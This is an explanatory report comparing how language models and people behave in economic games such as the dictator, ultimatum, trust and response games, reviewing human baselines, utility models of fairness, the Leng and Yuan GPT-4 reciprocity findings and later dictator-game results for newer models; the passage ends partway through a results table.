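# Fairness and reciprocity in large language models compared with people in economic experiments

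## The games and models economists use to measure fairness and reciprocity

Large language models are AI systems that learn from large collections of text to predict what comes next, and most people use them as chatbots. Economists have long studied fairness by having strangers divide small sums of money under fixed rules. In the past few years, researchers have had language models play the same games, partly out of curiosity about the models and partly because, as *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) notes, social scientists increasingly use models to simulate human behavior. In many of these games, models split money equally more often than people do. In an early experiment, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, also rewarded kindness less than people did. Both findings depend a good deal on which game the model played and what the researcher counted as fairness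 or kindness.

### Four games

Economists call the weight people give to what others receive "social preferences." To measure these preferences, they pay subjects according to the choices made, so that being generous costs money. They usually also keep subjects anonymous, so that nobody gives in order to be thanked.

The simplest design is the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. Given $10, the dictator might keep $7 and hand over $3. A dictator who cared only about money would keep all $10. *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Cochard and Flage, 2023) reports that in a 2011 meta-analysis by Christoph Engel, 64 percent of dictators gave something and the average gift was 28.3 percent of the sum. A later re-analysis, listed in the catalogue of replications in FORRT's *Dictator games*, found Engel's results robust, except that it matters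 whether the dictator can also take money from the other player.

Few dictators give close to the 28 percent average. Cooper and Kagel (2013), in *Other-Regarding Preferences*, a survey of the field, review an experiment by Forsythe and colleagues in which dictators most often gave nothing and a second cluster gave half. A language model that gave $2.80 of $10 every time would therefore match the human average but behave like almost none of the people.

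In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money, and both get nothing if the responder rejects the offer. Standard theory predicts tiny offers and no rejections, because even $2 out of $10 is better than nothing. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found an average offer of 40.4 percent of the sum and an average rejection rate of 16.2 percent. Average offers ranged from 26 percent in one Peruvian sample to 51 percent in one Japanese sample.

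High offers in this game are poor evidence of generosity. As Cooper and Kagel point out, responders reject low offers so often that proposers earn the most by offering around 40 to 45 percent, so a shrewd, selfish proposer may well make the same offer as a fair-minded one. When Forsythe and colleagues removed the responder's veto, the most common offer fell from half to zero. Higher stakes affect responders more than proposers. In a Slovak experiment by Slonim and Roth, raising the sum to three months' wages cut rejections of unequal offers from 26 to 14 percent, while the average offer fell only from 45 to 43 percent.

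The trust game adds a first move that can make both players richer. An investor sends money, the experimenter multiplies it (usually by three), and a trustee decides how much to return. If the investor sends $5 of a $10 stake, the trustee receives $15 and might send back $7. In the original 1995 experiment by Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, investors sent an average of $5.16 out of $10 and got back $4.66, a small loss that many later studies also found (Ashraf et al., 2006, *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*).

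The largest pool of trust-game data is in *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011), which covers 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. *The determinants of trust* reports that investors in these replications sent half of their money on average. It also reports newer data from large representative samples in Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and the United States, where investors sent an average of 6 units out of 10 and trustees returned 34 percent of what was available to them. Of these investors, 40 percent sent exactly half and another 28 percent sent everything.

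Response games are less famous but matter most for reciprocity. Charness and Rabin (2002) built a family of them in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*. Player A either takes an outside option, which ends the game, or gives it up and lets player B choose between two divisions. For example, A can take $7.50 and leave B nothing, or let B choose between $4 each and a division with $7.50 for A and $3.75 for B. Letting B choose looks kind here, because B would otherwise get nothing. The researcher can keep B's two divisions fixed and change only what A gave up. If the outside option is instead $5.50 for each player, A's decision to forgo it looks greedy, because A can gain by it only at B's expense.

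### Two utility functions

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and economists assume that a player picks the outcome with the highest number. They use these functions to state exactly what a player might care about besides money. A distributional preference depends only on who gets how much, regardless of how anyone has behaved.

The formula of Charness and Rabin covers both distributional preferences and a simple kind of reciprocity. It describes player B's utility when A ends up with π_A and B with π_B:

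U_B = (ρ·r + σ·s + θ·q) · π_A + (1 − ρ·r − σ·s − θ·q) · π_B

The first bracket is the weight B puts on A's payoff, and the second is the remaining weight, which B puts on B's own payoff. The variable r equals 1 when B is ahead of A, s equals 1 when B is behind, and q equals −1 when A has misbehaved. Each equals 0 otherwise. Researchers estimate ρ (rho), σ (sigma) and θ (theta). B's weight on A's payoff is ρ when B is ahead and σ when B is behind, and both weights drop by θ after A has treated B badly.

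Leaving θ aside, the familiar types of social preference are just ranges of ρ and σ:

| Preference | Range | When B is ahead | When B is behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | ρ = σ = 0 | B ignores A's payoff | B ignores A's payoff |
| Competition | σ ≤ ρ ≤ 0 | B would rather A had less, or is indifferent | B minds A's gains at least as much |
| Difference aversion | σ < 0 < ρ < 1 | B wants A to catch up | B wants to pull A down |
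| Social welfare | 1 ≥ ρ ≥ σ > 0 | B wants A to have more | B still wants A to have more, though no more strongly |

Difference aversion, also called inequity aversion, is a dislike of having either more or less than others. A player with social-welfare preferences wants everyone to have more, especially whoever has least, even if that widens the gap between players.

B's choice between $4 each and $7.50 for A with $3.75 for B shows how the ranges lead to different decisions. The equal division gives B a utility of 4 whatever the weights. B is behind in the unequal division, so its utility is (1 − σ) × 3.75 + σ × 7.50, or 3.75 + 3.75σ, which exceeds 4 when σ is greater than 1/15. A difference-averse B, with σ below zero, always takes the equal division. If B has even a modest concern for total gain, B gives up 25 cents to give A another $3.50. About half of the human subjects did this when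 A had made no earlier move. If A has misbehaved, the weight falls to σ − θ, which makes the generous choice less attractive to B.

Fehr and Schmidt published the other standard formula in 1999. In the notation of Cochard and Flage, player i, who receives x_i while player j receives x_j, has the utility

u_i = x_i − α_i · max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β_i · max(x_i − x_j, 0)

The function max(…, 0) returns the gap if it is positive and zero otherwise, so only one of the two penalties can apply at a time. The parameter α (alpha) measures how much a player dislikes being behind, in dollars of utility lost per dollar of gap, and β (beta) measures how much the player dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead (β ≤ α), and that β lies between 0 and 1. They thought it very implausible that β would equal 1, because such a player would be willing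 to throw away a dollar just to shrink a lead.

The formula predicts that a dictator splits the money equally if β is above one half and gives nothing if β is below it. Each dollar given away reduces the dictator's payoff by one dollar but narrows the lead over the recipient by two, which raises the dictator's utility by 2β. In the ultimatum game, the formula predicts that a responder with parameter α rejects any offer below α/(1 + 2α) of the total. With α = 1 the cutoff is a third, or $3.33 out of $10, and it never exceeds half for any value of α.

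This model predicts that intermediate gifts almost never occur. Individuals clearly do make them, but Cochard and Flage consider the prediction a satisfactory approximation for the dictator game. The model also requires people to differ. A population in which some players have β above ½ and many have β below it would produce the two clusters that Forsythe and colleagues saw.

Fehr and Schmidt's β is equivalent to ρ when player B is ahead, and their −α is equivalent to σ when B is behind. Their model is therefore the difference-aversion row of the table, with the extra condition that α is at least as large as β. In a dictator game with a fixed sum to divide, a difference-averse player with ρ above one half gives away half, and so does a player with social-welfare preferences and the same ρ, provided σ is below one half. If a language model splits $10 evenly, the result therefore doesn't show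 which of the two types of player it resembles. Only choices in which equality reduces the total can distinguish them.

Charness and Rabin gave such choices to 467 people in Barcelona and Berkeley. In the two-person dictator games, social-welfare preferences could explain 97 percent of B's decisions, while difference aversion could explain 75 percent. They estimated that B gave the other player's payoff a large weight when ahead and a weight close to zero when behind. They did not think this refuted Fehr and Schmidt, who had argued that their explanation needs only 40 percent of people to be difference-averse. Because people vary, a single pair of parameters summarizes a group with mixed preferences.

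### What counts as reciprocity

Positive reciprocity means treating someone better than one otherwise would because they were kind, and negative reciprocity means treating someone worse because they were unkind. It is hard to establish how one would have treated them otherwise, and many experiments lack this comparison.

A trustee who receives $15 from an investor and sends back $7 may be acting out of gratitude, but other motives could produce the same return. After receiving the $15, the trustee is richer than the investor, and a person who dislikes being ahead, or who simply likes others to have money, might send $7 to anyone in the investor's position. The return therefore shows generosity toward a poorer player without establishing that the investor's earlier kindness had any effect.

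In *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, Cox (2004) used three games, each played by different people, to separate trust and reciprocity from other motives. The first was an ordinary trust game in which both players started with $10. In the second, the investor could send money, which the experimenter tripled, but the trustee could send nothing back, so trust could not explain any gift. In the third, the investor had no choice to make. The experimenter gave each pair the same unequal sums that a pair in the first game had reached through a real transfer, without telling them where the amounts came from, and the trustee then decided how much to give the investor. If trustees return more in the first game than in the third, the difference is due to the investor's decision to send money.

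Investors sent an average of $5.97 in the full game and $3.63 when trustees could not send anything back. Trustees returned an average of $4.94 after a real transfer and gave $2.06 without one, so about two fifths of the apparent repayment was money they would have given anyway. The remaining $2.88 is the estimate of positive reciprocity, but it is uncertain. With 32 pairs in each of the two games, the difference was significant in a comparison of means (p = 0.018) and in a regression, borderline in a rank test (p = 0.061), and not significant in a test that compared the full distributions (p = 0.219).

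The evidence for reciprocity from these games has not held up well. In *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026) repeated the three games online with participants in the United States. Investors again sent less when trustees could not return anything. However, trustees did not return significantly less when they had received the money automatically, so there was no clear sign of reciprocity beyond ordinary concern for the other player. Charness and Rabin had reached a similar view from their response games, where a kind first move by player A did little to make player B more generous.

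The main human evidence for positive reciprocity comes from gift-exchange experiments, which imitate a labor market. An employer offers a wage, and a worker who accepts it chooses how much effort to put in, knowing that effort costs the worker money and that the employer cannot enforce it. Workers with higher wages tend to choose more effort. In a 2000 survey article, Fehr and Gächter cited such experiments and trust games as evidence of positive reciprocity. Cox objected that the gift-exchange designs they cited, like the plain trust game, cannot separate reciprocity from other motives, because a well-paid worker may share with an employer out of altruism or a dislike of earning more than the employer. Cooper and Kagel describe the gift-exchange literature as the subject of heated debate.

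The evidence for negative reciprocity is stronger. In a 1995 experiment that Cooper and Kagel review, Sally Blount compared ultimatum offers made by a player with offers drawn at random by a computer, and responders accepted lower offers from the computer. If they only disliked being behind, their cutoff would have been the same in both cases. But they were no more willing to accept low offers from a disinterested third party than from the proposer, which does not fit a simple story of revenge on a greedy opponent. Charness and Rabin found that B withdrew generosity after a selfish move by A, and sometimes paid to punish it. In their formula, q can be −1 or 0 but never +1, so θ captures the response to bad treatment and there is no term for rewarding good treatment.

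The human baseline for repaying kindness is therefore low. In a properly controlled trust game, a language model that returns no more after a kind act than after a neutral one could be close to the average American online participant.

### A language model as the subject

To test a model, a researcher turns the instructions into a prompt, the text the model receives, and reads the decision from its reply. In a typical prompt from *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026), the model plays an investor with $100. Any money it invests with a banker triples, and the banker then decides how much to return. The model must choose one amount and put the number in square brackets so that a program can collect it.

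Small details of wording can matter a lot. In the banker's prompt, which also appears in *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of behavioral-science tests for AI models, the investor has already put in $50 and the banker holds $150. The prompt includes the line "the goal for each player is to earn more", which is close to an instruction to be selfish. It also leaves the fair answer ambiguous. The investor still has $50 that never went in, so if the banker splits the pot evenly by returning $75, the investor ends up with $125 and the banker with $75. Equal payoffs require a return of only $50. There is also no control prompt in which the banker gets the $150 without anyone having been kind, so the answer measures generosity but cannot by itself measure reciprocity.

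Controls like Cox's are easy to write for a model. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) paired the trust game with a version in which the recipient could not return anything, which isolates the first player's trust. A control for the second player, in which the first player has shown no kindness, takes one more prompt. A referee of Cox's paper objected that players may apply different rules of thumb in the three games, in which case the differences between the games do not reveal one stable set of preferences. This objection applies even more strongly to models, because each control is a new text, which can change the answer for reasons unrelated to fairness.

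Because a model's output is partly random, researchers run the same prompt many times, each in a fresh conversation, and report the average and spread of the answers. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less likely options. Near zero, it nearly always takes the most likely one, so repeated runs give roughly the same answer. At higher settings the answers vary more. A hundred runs of one model show how one system responds to one text, so they are not equivalent to responses from a hundred people. A narrow spread may reflect a low temperature as much as a firm preference.

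The model also earns nothing. Researchers usually describe imaginary payoffs to it, and often an imaginary other player. Human experiments suggest that both differences could matter. Johnson and Mislin found that people send significantly different amounts when they play against a simulated counterpart. Oosterbeek and colleagues excluded studies without real payment from their meta-analysis. When Charness and Rabin asked students in Barcelona how they would behave in hypothetical games, some of the answers suggested more difference aversion than the same researchers saw in games played for money. If imaginary money makes people look more egalitarian, comparing a model's hypothetical choices with people's paid choices will exaggerate the gap between them.

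Finally, the kind of model tested matters. A base model has learned only to predict text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, in part by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Chatbots and most of the models in published experiments are post-trained. The most direct way to see whether post-training changed how a model divides money is to run the base and post-trained versions through the same game. The two versions can rarely be tested in exactly the same way, because a base model continues a document while an assistant answers a question. The researcher may have to rewrite the instructions for the base model as a text with a blank at the end.

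## The GPT-4 experiment that found strong fairness and weak reciprocity

The claim that a language model is fairer than people but reciprocates kindness less comes from *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, by Yan Leng of the University of Texas at Austin and Yuan Yuan of the University of California, Davis. The first two versions, posted in December 2023 and February 2024, centered on GPT-4. The third, posted in October 2024, covers eight models and no longer includes the claim.

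### What GPT-4 had to choose

Leng and Yuan used games from Charness and Rabin so that they could compare GPT-4's choices with those of paid participants in Barcelona and Berkeley. GPT-4 played as player B, either with no move by A or after A had given up an outside option. The second version of the paper reports results for 22 games.

Leng and Yuan gave GPT-4 neutral instructions and asked it to reason before it answered. They set the temperature close to zero and collected about 15 answers per game.

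Most of the argument depends on three pairs of divisions. A division written (750, 400) gives 750 units to A and 400 to B. In Berkeley, 100 units were worth a dollar.

The first pair is (400, 400) or (750, 400). B gets 400 either way, so choosing the equal split denies A 350 units without benefiting B. In the second pair, (400, 400) or (750, 375), B must give up 25 units for A to get another 350. In the third, (0, 800) or (400, 400), B can keep everything or give A half.

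Each pair of divisions appears once with no move by A and once after a kind move. In every kind move, A turns down 750 or 800 for itself, which would have left B with nothing, and lets B choose the division. The table shows the share who picked the second division in each pair, with changes in percentage points.

| B's choice | GPT-4, no move by A | GPT-4, after a kind move | Change | People, no move by A | People, after a kind move | Change |
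|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (400, 400) or (750, 400) | 86.7% | 46.7% | −40 | 69% | 94% | +25 |
| (400, 400) or (750, 375) | 6.7% | 0% | −7 | about 50% | 39% | about −11 |
| (0, 800) or (400, 400) | 86.7% | 20% | −67 | 22% | 55% | +33 |

With 15 answers per game, 86.7 percent is 13 answers, 46.7 percent is seven, 20 percent is three and 6.7 percent is one.

### Where the fairness is

GPT-4's fairness is clearest in the third pair. With no move by A, it gave away half of the 800 units in 13 of 15 answers, although this nominally cost B 400 units. Only 22 percent of people made the same choice.

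In the second pair, GPT-4 chose the equal split 14 times out of 15. Its choices could reflect either a preference for equality or pure selfishness, because the equal split also pays B 25 units more than the alternative. About half of the people gave up the 25 units to make A richer, so GPT-4 was less generous than people on this pair.

In the first pair, a player who dislikes unequal payoffs can choose the equal division at no cost. Of the people who played, 31 percent did so, compared with GPT-4 in only two of 15 answers.

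In Charness and Rabin's utility function, B puts weight ρ on A's payoff when B is ahead and weight σ when B is behind. In the third pair, keeping everything is worth (1 − ρ) × 800 to B and the equal split is worth 400, so B shares only if ρ is above one half. In the first pair, the unequal division is worth 400 + 350σ, which beats 400 only if σ is above zero. In the second pair, B gives up the 25 units only if σ is above 1/15. GPT-4's most common choices when A had made no move therefore imply a ρ above one half and a σ between zero and 1/15.

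That combination falls in the range for social-welfare preferences. Difference aversion requires a negative σ, and the first pair is evidence against that. "Strong fairness" is a reasonable name for what GPT-4 did in the third pair if it means a readiness to share with someone who would otherwise get nothing, but not if it means a dislike of unequal payoffs as such.

### What kindness did to GPT-4's choices

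After a kind move, GPT-4 treated A worse in all three pairs. The change in the second pair is a single answer, which means nothing by itself, but the other two changes are large. In the first pair, eight of 15 answers kept A at 400, although letting A have 750 would have cost GPT-4 nothing and A had just passed up 750 in a way that could only help B. Only 6 percent of people did the same. In the third pair, GPT-4 shared in three answers after the kind move, down from 13.

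GPT-4 responded to kindness in the wrong direction, so "weak positive reciprocity" understates the result. A player with weak reciprocity would respond a little or not at all. A strong taste for equality doesn't explain the result either, because kindness moved GPT-4 toward the equal split in the first pair and away from it in the third. In both pairs, kindness made GPT-4 more likely to choose the option that gave A less. GPT-4's weight on A's payoff therefore fell after a kind act, which Charness and Rabin's utility function allows only after a bad one.

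It is hard to find one explanation for both changes. GPT-4 may have seen A's move as self-interested. In the first pair, A gave up a certain 750 and could still end up with 750, so the move might have cost A nothing. Charness and Rabin had a similar worry about people. In one version of the second pair, A turned down 725 and could hope for 750, so they ran another in which A turned down 800 and was sure to lose. In both versions, 38 percent of people made the generous choice. Suspicion of A's motives also fails to explain GPT-4's behavior in the third pair, where A gave up 800 and could get back at most 400.

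Another possible explanation is what Charness and Rabin call a complicity effect. In their data, B seemed to become more self-interested merely because A had taken part in the decision, perhaps because B no longer felt fully responsible for the outcome. This could explain why GPT-4 kept the 800 units in the third pair, but not its behavior in the first, where B's own payoff is not at stake. Leng and Yuan themselves suspected that GPT-4's profile came from post-training.

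### How people behaved in the same games

The claim that GPT-4 reciprocates less than people also depends on how much people reciprocate. Charness and Rabin concluded that "positive reciprocity is not a strong force in experimental settings." Their data allow a direct check, because they offered the same pair of divisions after different moves by A. The next table gives the share of people who picked the second division. It lists each result separately where Charness and Rabin repeated a game or varied its outside options.

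| B's choice | No move by A | After a kind move | After an unkind move |
|---|---|---|---|
| (400, 400) or (750, 400) | 69% | 94% | 67% |
| (400, 400) or (750, 375) | 48%, 50% | 38%, 38%, 39% | 7%, 18% |
| (300, 600) or (700, 500) | 33% | 25% | not run |
| (200, 700) or (600, 600) | 73% | 78% | not run |
| (0, 800) or (400, 400) | 22% | 55% | 56% (see below) |
| (800, 200) or (0, 0) | 0% | not run | 9%, 12% |

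In the second, third and fourth rows, kindness had little or no effect. People were slightly less willing to pay 25 units for A's benefit after a kind move than after no move, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.14). Who would end up ahead mattered far more. In both the third and fourth rows, B could sacrifice 100 units to give A another 400, and 73 percent did so when it left the two players level, compared with 33 percent when it left B behind.

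The rise in the fifth row, from 22 to 55 percent of Bs giving half, is weaker evidence that people repay kindness than it looks, because a similar rise occurred when A had not been kind. Charness and Rabin also ran a version in which A turned down (0, 800), an outside option that would have given B everything. All 32 people in the role of A turned it down, which was no favor to B, yet 56 percent of Bs shared equally. Charness and Rabin had expected about the same result as in the game with no move by A, and their summary figures count this version as one in which A effectively made no move. The result puzzled them, and the only explanation they could offer was that A had openly objected to getting nothing, which made it harder for B to justify taking everything.

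The GPT-4 experiment uses the same game as the human comparison for the "unkind" version of its third pair. A researcher who treats A's move in that game as unkind would conclude that people become more generous when someone is unkind to them.

Only the first row shows clear positive reciprocity. People let A have the extra 350 units more often after a kind move (94 percent, in Barcelona) than after no move (69 percent, in Berkeley). The difference between cities probably does not explain the gap, because a separate Barcelona experiment with a very similar choice and no move by A found 66 percent. Charness and Rabin concluded only that some people will lower another person's payoff to match their own when they feel neutral toward that person, and that most of them stop when the person has just been kind. They also noted that the finding rested on one game in one session with 36 people.

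Unkindness had a much stronger effect. After A turned down 550 for each player, the share of people willing to give up 25 units for A fell from about half to 7 percent in Barcelona and 18 percent in Berkeley. Charness and Rabin call this "concern withdrawal," in which people stop making sacrifices for someone who has shown no concern for them. Active punishment was less common. When A had made no move, nobody rejected (800, 200) to leave both players with nothing, and only about one in ten did so after A passed up an equal split. Even when it cost nothing to punish an apparently mean move, only about a third of people did.

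People punished more readily in two games with three players. Player A first turned down 800 for everyone, which left player C to decide which of the other two got 1,200 and which got only 100 or 200. C received 400 either way, and gave A the low payoff 83 percent of the time.

Across all the two-player games in which B could pay to help A, people playing B did so 44 percent of the time when A had made no move, 36 percent after A had helped them and 11 percent after A had hurt them. Excluding the puzzling version of the third pair lowers the first figure to 41 percent, which is still above the rate after help.

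The design could have muted people's gratitude. To get more data, Charness and Rabin had each B decide before finding out what A had done. B knew the decision would count only if A had passed up the outside option, so B was responding to a kindness that might not have happened. Charness and Rabin did not think this made an important difference, though they cited earlier studies that disagreed on the point.

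A model that failed to reward kindness in these games would therefore look fairly human in most of them. GPT-4 is unusual because it became much less generous in the first and third pairs. The first pair is better evidence of a real difference from people, since the human response to kindness is clear only in that pair. For the third, it is safer to say that GPT-4 stopped sharing when A had made a move, while people started sharing.

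### Errors and thin data in the GPT-4 results

Several numbers in the second version of the paper are inconsistent. Leng and Yuan write in the text that GPT-4 chose (750, 400) about 20 percent of the time after a kind move, but their table of results implies 46.7 percent. They may have used the wrong row, since 20 percent is the correct figure for the third pair after a kind move. The direction of the change is the same either way, but its size is 67 points using the figure in the text and 40 using the one in the table.

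A second mismatch affects the claim about fairness. Leng and Yuan estimated that GPT-4 put a weight of 0.370 on A's payoff when GPT-4 was ahead, which they call charity. They describe this as larger than the human weight, but Charness and Rabin's estimate for people is 0.423. Taken at face value, these estimates mean GPT-4 was slightly less charitable than people.

The estimate also fits badly with the choice that best supports the claim. A player with a ρ of 0.370 would value keeping all 800 units in the third pair at 504 and an equal split at 400, so it would keep everything. GPT-4 did that in only two of 15 answers when A had made no move, but in 12 of 15 after A had made a kind move, so no single weight describes both cases. The estimate for people fits better, since a ρ of 0.423 also implies keeping everything, and 78 percent of them did.

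The paper also prints two different values for σ. In the human data, Charness and Rabin estimated σ at −0.014 without reciprocity and 0.023 with it. For GPT-4, the raw choices in the first two pairs are a better guide than either printed value.

The sample is also small, with 15 answers to each game, and at near-zero temperature those answers are far from independent. They still vary because some randomness remains and a small difference early in the written reasoning can change the conclusion. If the answers were independent, the fall from 13 to seven in the first pair would be right at the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.05 in Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts), and the fall from 13 to three in the third pair would be far beyond it (p < 0.001).

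Each version with a kind move is longer and more complicated than the version without one, so GPT-4 may have reacted to the complication rather than the kindness. Separating the two would take several wordings of each game, plus a version in which A makes a move that is neither kind nor unkind. More repetitions of the same wording would not have helped much.

### Groups and repayment

Other experiments in the same paper make it harder to conclude that GPT-4 simply ignores kindness. When Leng and Yuan told GPT-4 that the other player belonged to its own group, it rewarded that player 40 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for a player from another group and 10 percent when they mentioned no groups. The own-group label quadrupled the rate and the other-group label barely changed it, so GPT-4 favored insiders but showed little sign of hostility to outsiders.

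More recent work gives a reason to be cautious about interpreting the effects of labels of this kind. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) found that agents built on twelve of the language models tested favored their own group. When the agents could keep points for themselves, the median effect of the label fell from about 6 points to about 2.

In another test, GPT-4 returned half of what it had received. This seems inconsistent with the response games, where a kind act made GPT-4 less generous, but a return alone is evidence of generosity, not necessarily of reciprocity. Later trust games, such as those in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025), test repayment more directly.

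### The third version

In October 2024 Leng and Yuan replaced most of this with a new study under the old title. It covers GPT-3.5, GPT-4, four of Meta's LLaMA models and two models from Mistral AI. It omits the comparison of GPT-4 with people in particular games and the conclusion that GPT-4 was fairer and less reciprocal than they were. The journal version was retitled *SUVA*, after the framework Leng and Yuan developed for auditing what models write and decide.

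Two months after the third version appeared, *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (2024) repeated the original claim that GPT-4 showed "a stronger inclination toward fairness than humans." It also reported that GPT-4 retaliated more consistently against harmful behavior.

The new study uses many more games. Each payoff is 0, 200, 400 or 600 points, which gives 16 possible divisions between two players and 240 ordered pairs of different divisions. Each model chose from every pair five times, for 1,200 answers per model. Leng and Yuan estimated how strongly four motives predicted the choices: a higher payoff for the model, a bigger lead over the other player, a smaller gap between the two, and a larger total. They call the last motive social welfare, although it gives no extra weight to the player who has least.

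Most models mixed self-interest with a moderate preference for a larger total payoff. Their preference for smaller gaps between players' payoffs was generally weaker than either, though it was fairly strong in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B. GPT-4 was less self-interested than GPT-3.5, and the larger Mistral model was less self-interested than the smaller one. Among the LLaMA models, the more capable ones were more self-interested. These results don't support the idea that language models in general care most about equality. They fit better with the first pair of the original experiment, where GPT-4 let the other player get ahead when this didn't reduce its own payoff.

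Leng and Yuan also checked whether the results depended on the setup. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.8 made little difference, and neither did changing the stated value of 100 points from one cent to $10,000. But asking for step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4 and Mixtral more generous, and the largest LLaMA 3 model more selfish. The original experiment had also asked GPT-4 to reason first, so some of GPT-4's generosity there may have come from that request.

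Group labels again affected GPT-4, which gave more weight to the total payoff and less to its own when the other player shared its group. The largest LLaMA 3 model did the same. The other six models showed small effects or none.

On reciprocity, the third version seems to reverse the first two. Every model except the small Mistral 7B treated a player who had helped it better than one who had harmed it, and the two GPT models did so most strongly. Leng and Yuan describe their behavior as robust, human-like reciprocity. The apparent reversal owes much to a change in what they measured. The new index is

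reciprocity = P(helpful choice after a helpful act) − P(helpful choice after a harmful act)

where P stands for the share of answers. It has no term for what the model does when the other player has done nothing. Suppose one model makes the helpful choice 60 percent of the time by default, keeps doing so after a helpful act, and drops to 20 percent after a harmful one. A second model makes it 20 percent of the time by default, rises to 60 percent after a helpful act, and stays at 20 after a harmful one. Both score 40 points. The first only punishes and the second only rewards.

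The human data show how the index can mislead. In Charness and Rabin's games, people paid to help A 36 percent of the time after A had helped them and 11 percent after A had hurt them. The index would give them a high score, 25 points, but all of it came from withdrawing help after bad treatment. When A had made no move, their rate was 44 percent, so A's kindness did not increase help. A high score for GPT-4 is therefore compatible with the original finding, because a model could become less generous after kindness and still score well if unkindness reduced its generosity even more.

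Leng and Yuan may already have the data to settle this. The games in the reciprocity test use pairs of divisions that the models also faced in plain games, where no one had acted beforehand. Subtracting each model's answers in the plain games from its answers after a helpful act would estimate positive reciprocity, and the same subtraction after a harmful act would estimate negative reciprocity. The estimates would be imperfect because the two sets of prompts are worded differently, but they would still be more informative than the combined index.

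The study also tested what it calls indirect reciprocity, in which the model watches one player help or harm another. Several models, including GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, responded about as strongly to this as to their own treatment. People usually care more about what others do to them.

Two other parts of the third version give conflicting evidence on whether GPT-4 rewards kindness. The first is a set of business tasks that do include a neutral baseline. In one, GPT-4 acted as a streaming company's customer-service chatbot and decided how many free hours to give a customer after a day-long outage. It offered considerably more to customers who had praised the service than to those it knew nothing about. In another, it set commission rates for social media influencers. Compared with newcomers, those who had posted favorably about the brand got rates 0.84 standard deviations higher, and those who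 had posted negative content got rates 0.52 standard deviations lower.

This is closer to positive reciprocity as economists define it, and the reward for good treatment was larger than the penalty for bad treatment. But a company also has commercial reasons to keep its fans happy and to pay more for influencers who like its products, so a model that had learned business sense would behave this way without any tendency to return favors. The tasks also have no human comparison, so they cannot show whether GPT-4 rewards kindness more or less than people do.

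Leng and Yuan also analyzed the reasoning that the models wrote before answering. They had another model, GPT-4o, label each sentence with the value it expressed, such as self-interest, fairness or positive reciprocity. They then estimated how mentioning a value changed the chance of a helpful choice within the same game. Leng stresses that these values are only strings of text, according to McCombs School of Business' *Audits Help Change a Chatbot's Bad Behavior*.

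When the other player had acted directly on the model, seven of the eight models, all except GPT-4, were 16 to 42 percentage points more likely to help if their reasoning mentioned repaying kindness. Mentioning retaliation lowered the chance of a helpful choice by 17 to 20 points in GPT-4 and the largest LLaMA 3 model, but had no such effect in the others. This asymmetry in GPT-4 also appeared in the first two versions, which used an earlier release of the model and far fewer games.

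The evidence is indirect, because a model can repay kindness without writing that it is doing so. GPT-4's written values also predicted its decisions less well when the other player had helped or harmed it. Together with the payoffs, they predicted 78 percent of its choices in those games, compared with 98 percent in the plain division games.

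## How much language models give when they divide money

Most of the language models that researchers tested up to 2025 gave away half the money when the instructions were neutral and the recipient had no say. People give about 28 percent on average. But when researchers told models that giving less would leave them with more, some of the newest gave almost nothing, while others still gave a third or more. The most recent models tested came out in the second half of 2025, so these results may not hold for models released in 2026.

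### Gifts in the dictator game

Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, wrote ten neutral versions of the dictator game and ran each one ten times on eight models, including DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3 Haiku, Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. They repeated this with different amounts, different units (including liters of water and kilograms of rice) and different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation. Most models typically gave half throughout. When models departed from half, they usually gave more. Grok, Gemini and Llama 3 70B often gave away most of the money, and only the small Qwen 2.5 7B tended to keep it. A weakness of the study is that each model also converted its own free-text answers into numbers, so a misread answer could be recorded as the model's choice.

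Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, collected 100 answers from each of four models on how to divide $100. GPT-4o gave exactly $50 every time. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 2.5 7B also gave significantly more than people did, but Llama 3.1 8B did not. The human figures came from a 2024 study by Mei and colleagues, who used data from an online platform for classroom experiments. The 88,595 players were mostly students, according to PsyPost's *ChatGPT exhibits higher altruism and cooperativeness than the average human*. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, also found that most models favored equal splits in similar games.

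The results look very different in Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*. They took their instructions from a 2011 ultimatum experiment that Andersen and colleagues ran in villages in Northeast India. Stakes in that experiment ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. Andersen and colleagues wanted to see how responders reacted to low offers, so their instructions explained that a proposer who offers the minimum can leave with the most money. Polachek and colleagues kept this advice, adapted the text for a dictator game, added a stake of 200,000 rupees and asked each model to respond "as if you are human." They sought 300 answers per model for each game and stake.

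The table shows the average share each model gave at the four stakes people also faced. The ranges run from the lowest to the highest average at a single stake. The newest models come first.

| Player | Dictator gift | Range across stakes | Ultimatum offer | Range across stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4% | 0.5–10% | 20% | 8–37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 20–50% | 37% | 30–40% |
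| GPT-5 | 31% | 13–46% | 45% | 42–50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | 13–34% | 38% | 35–45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0–0.1% | 4% | 3–6% |
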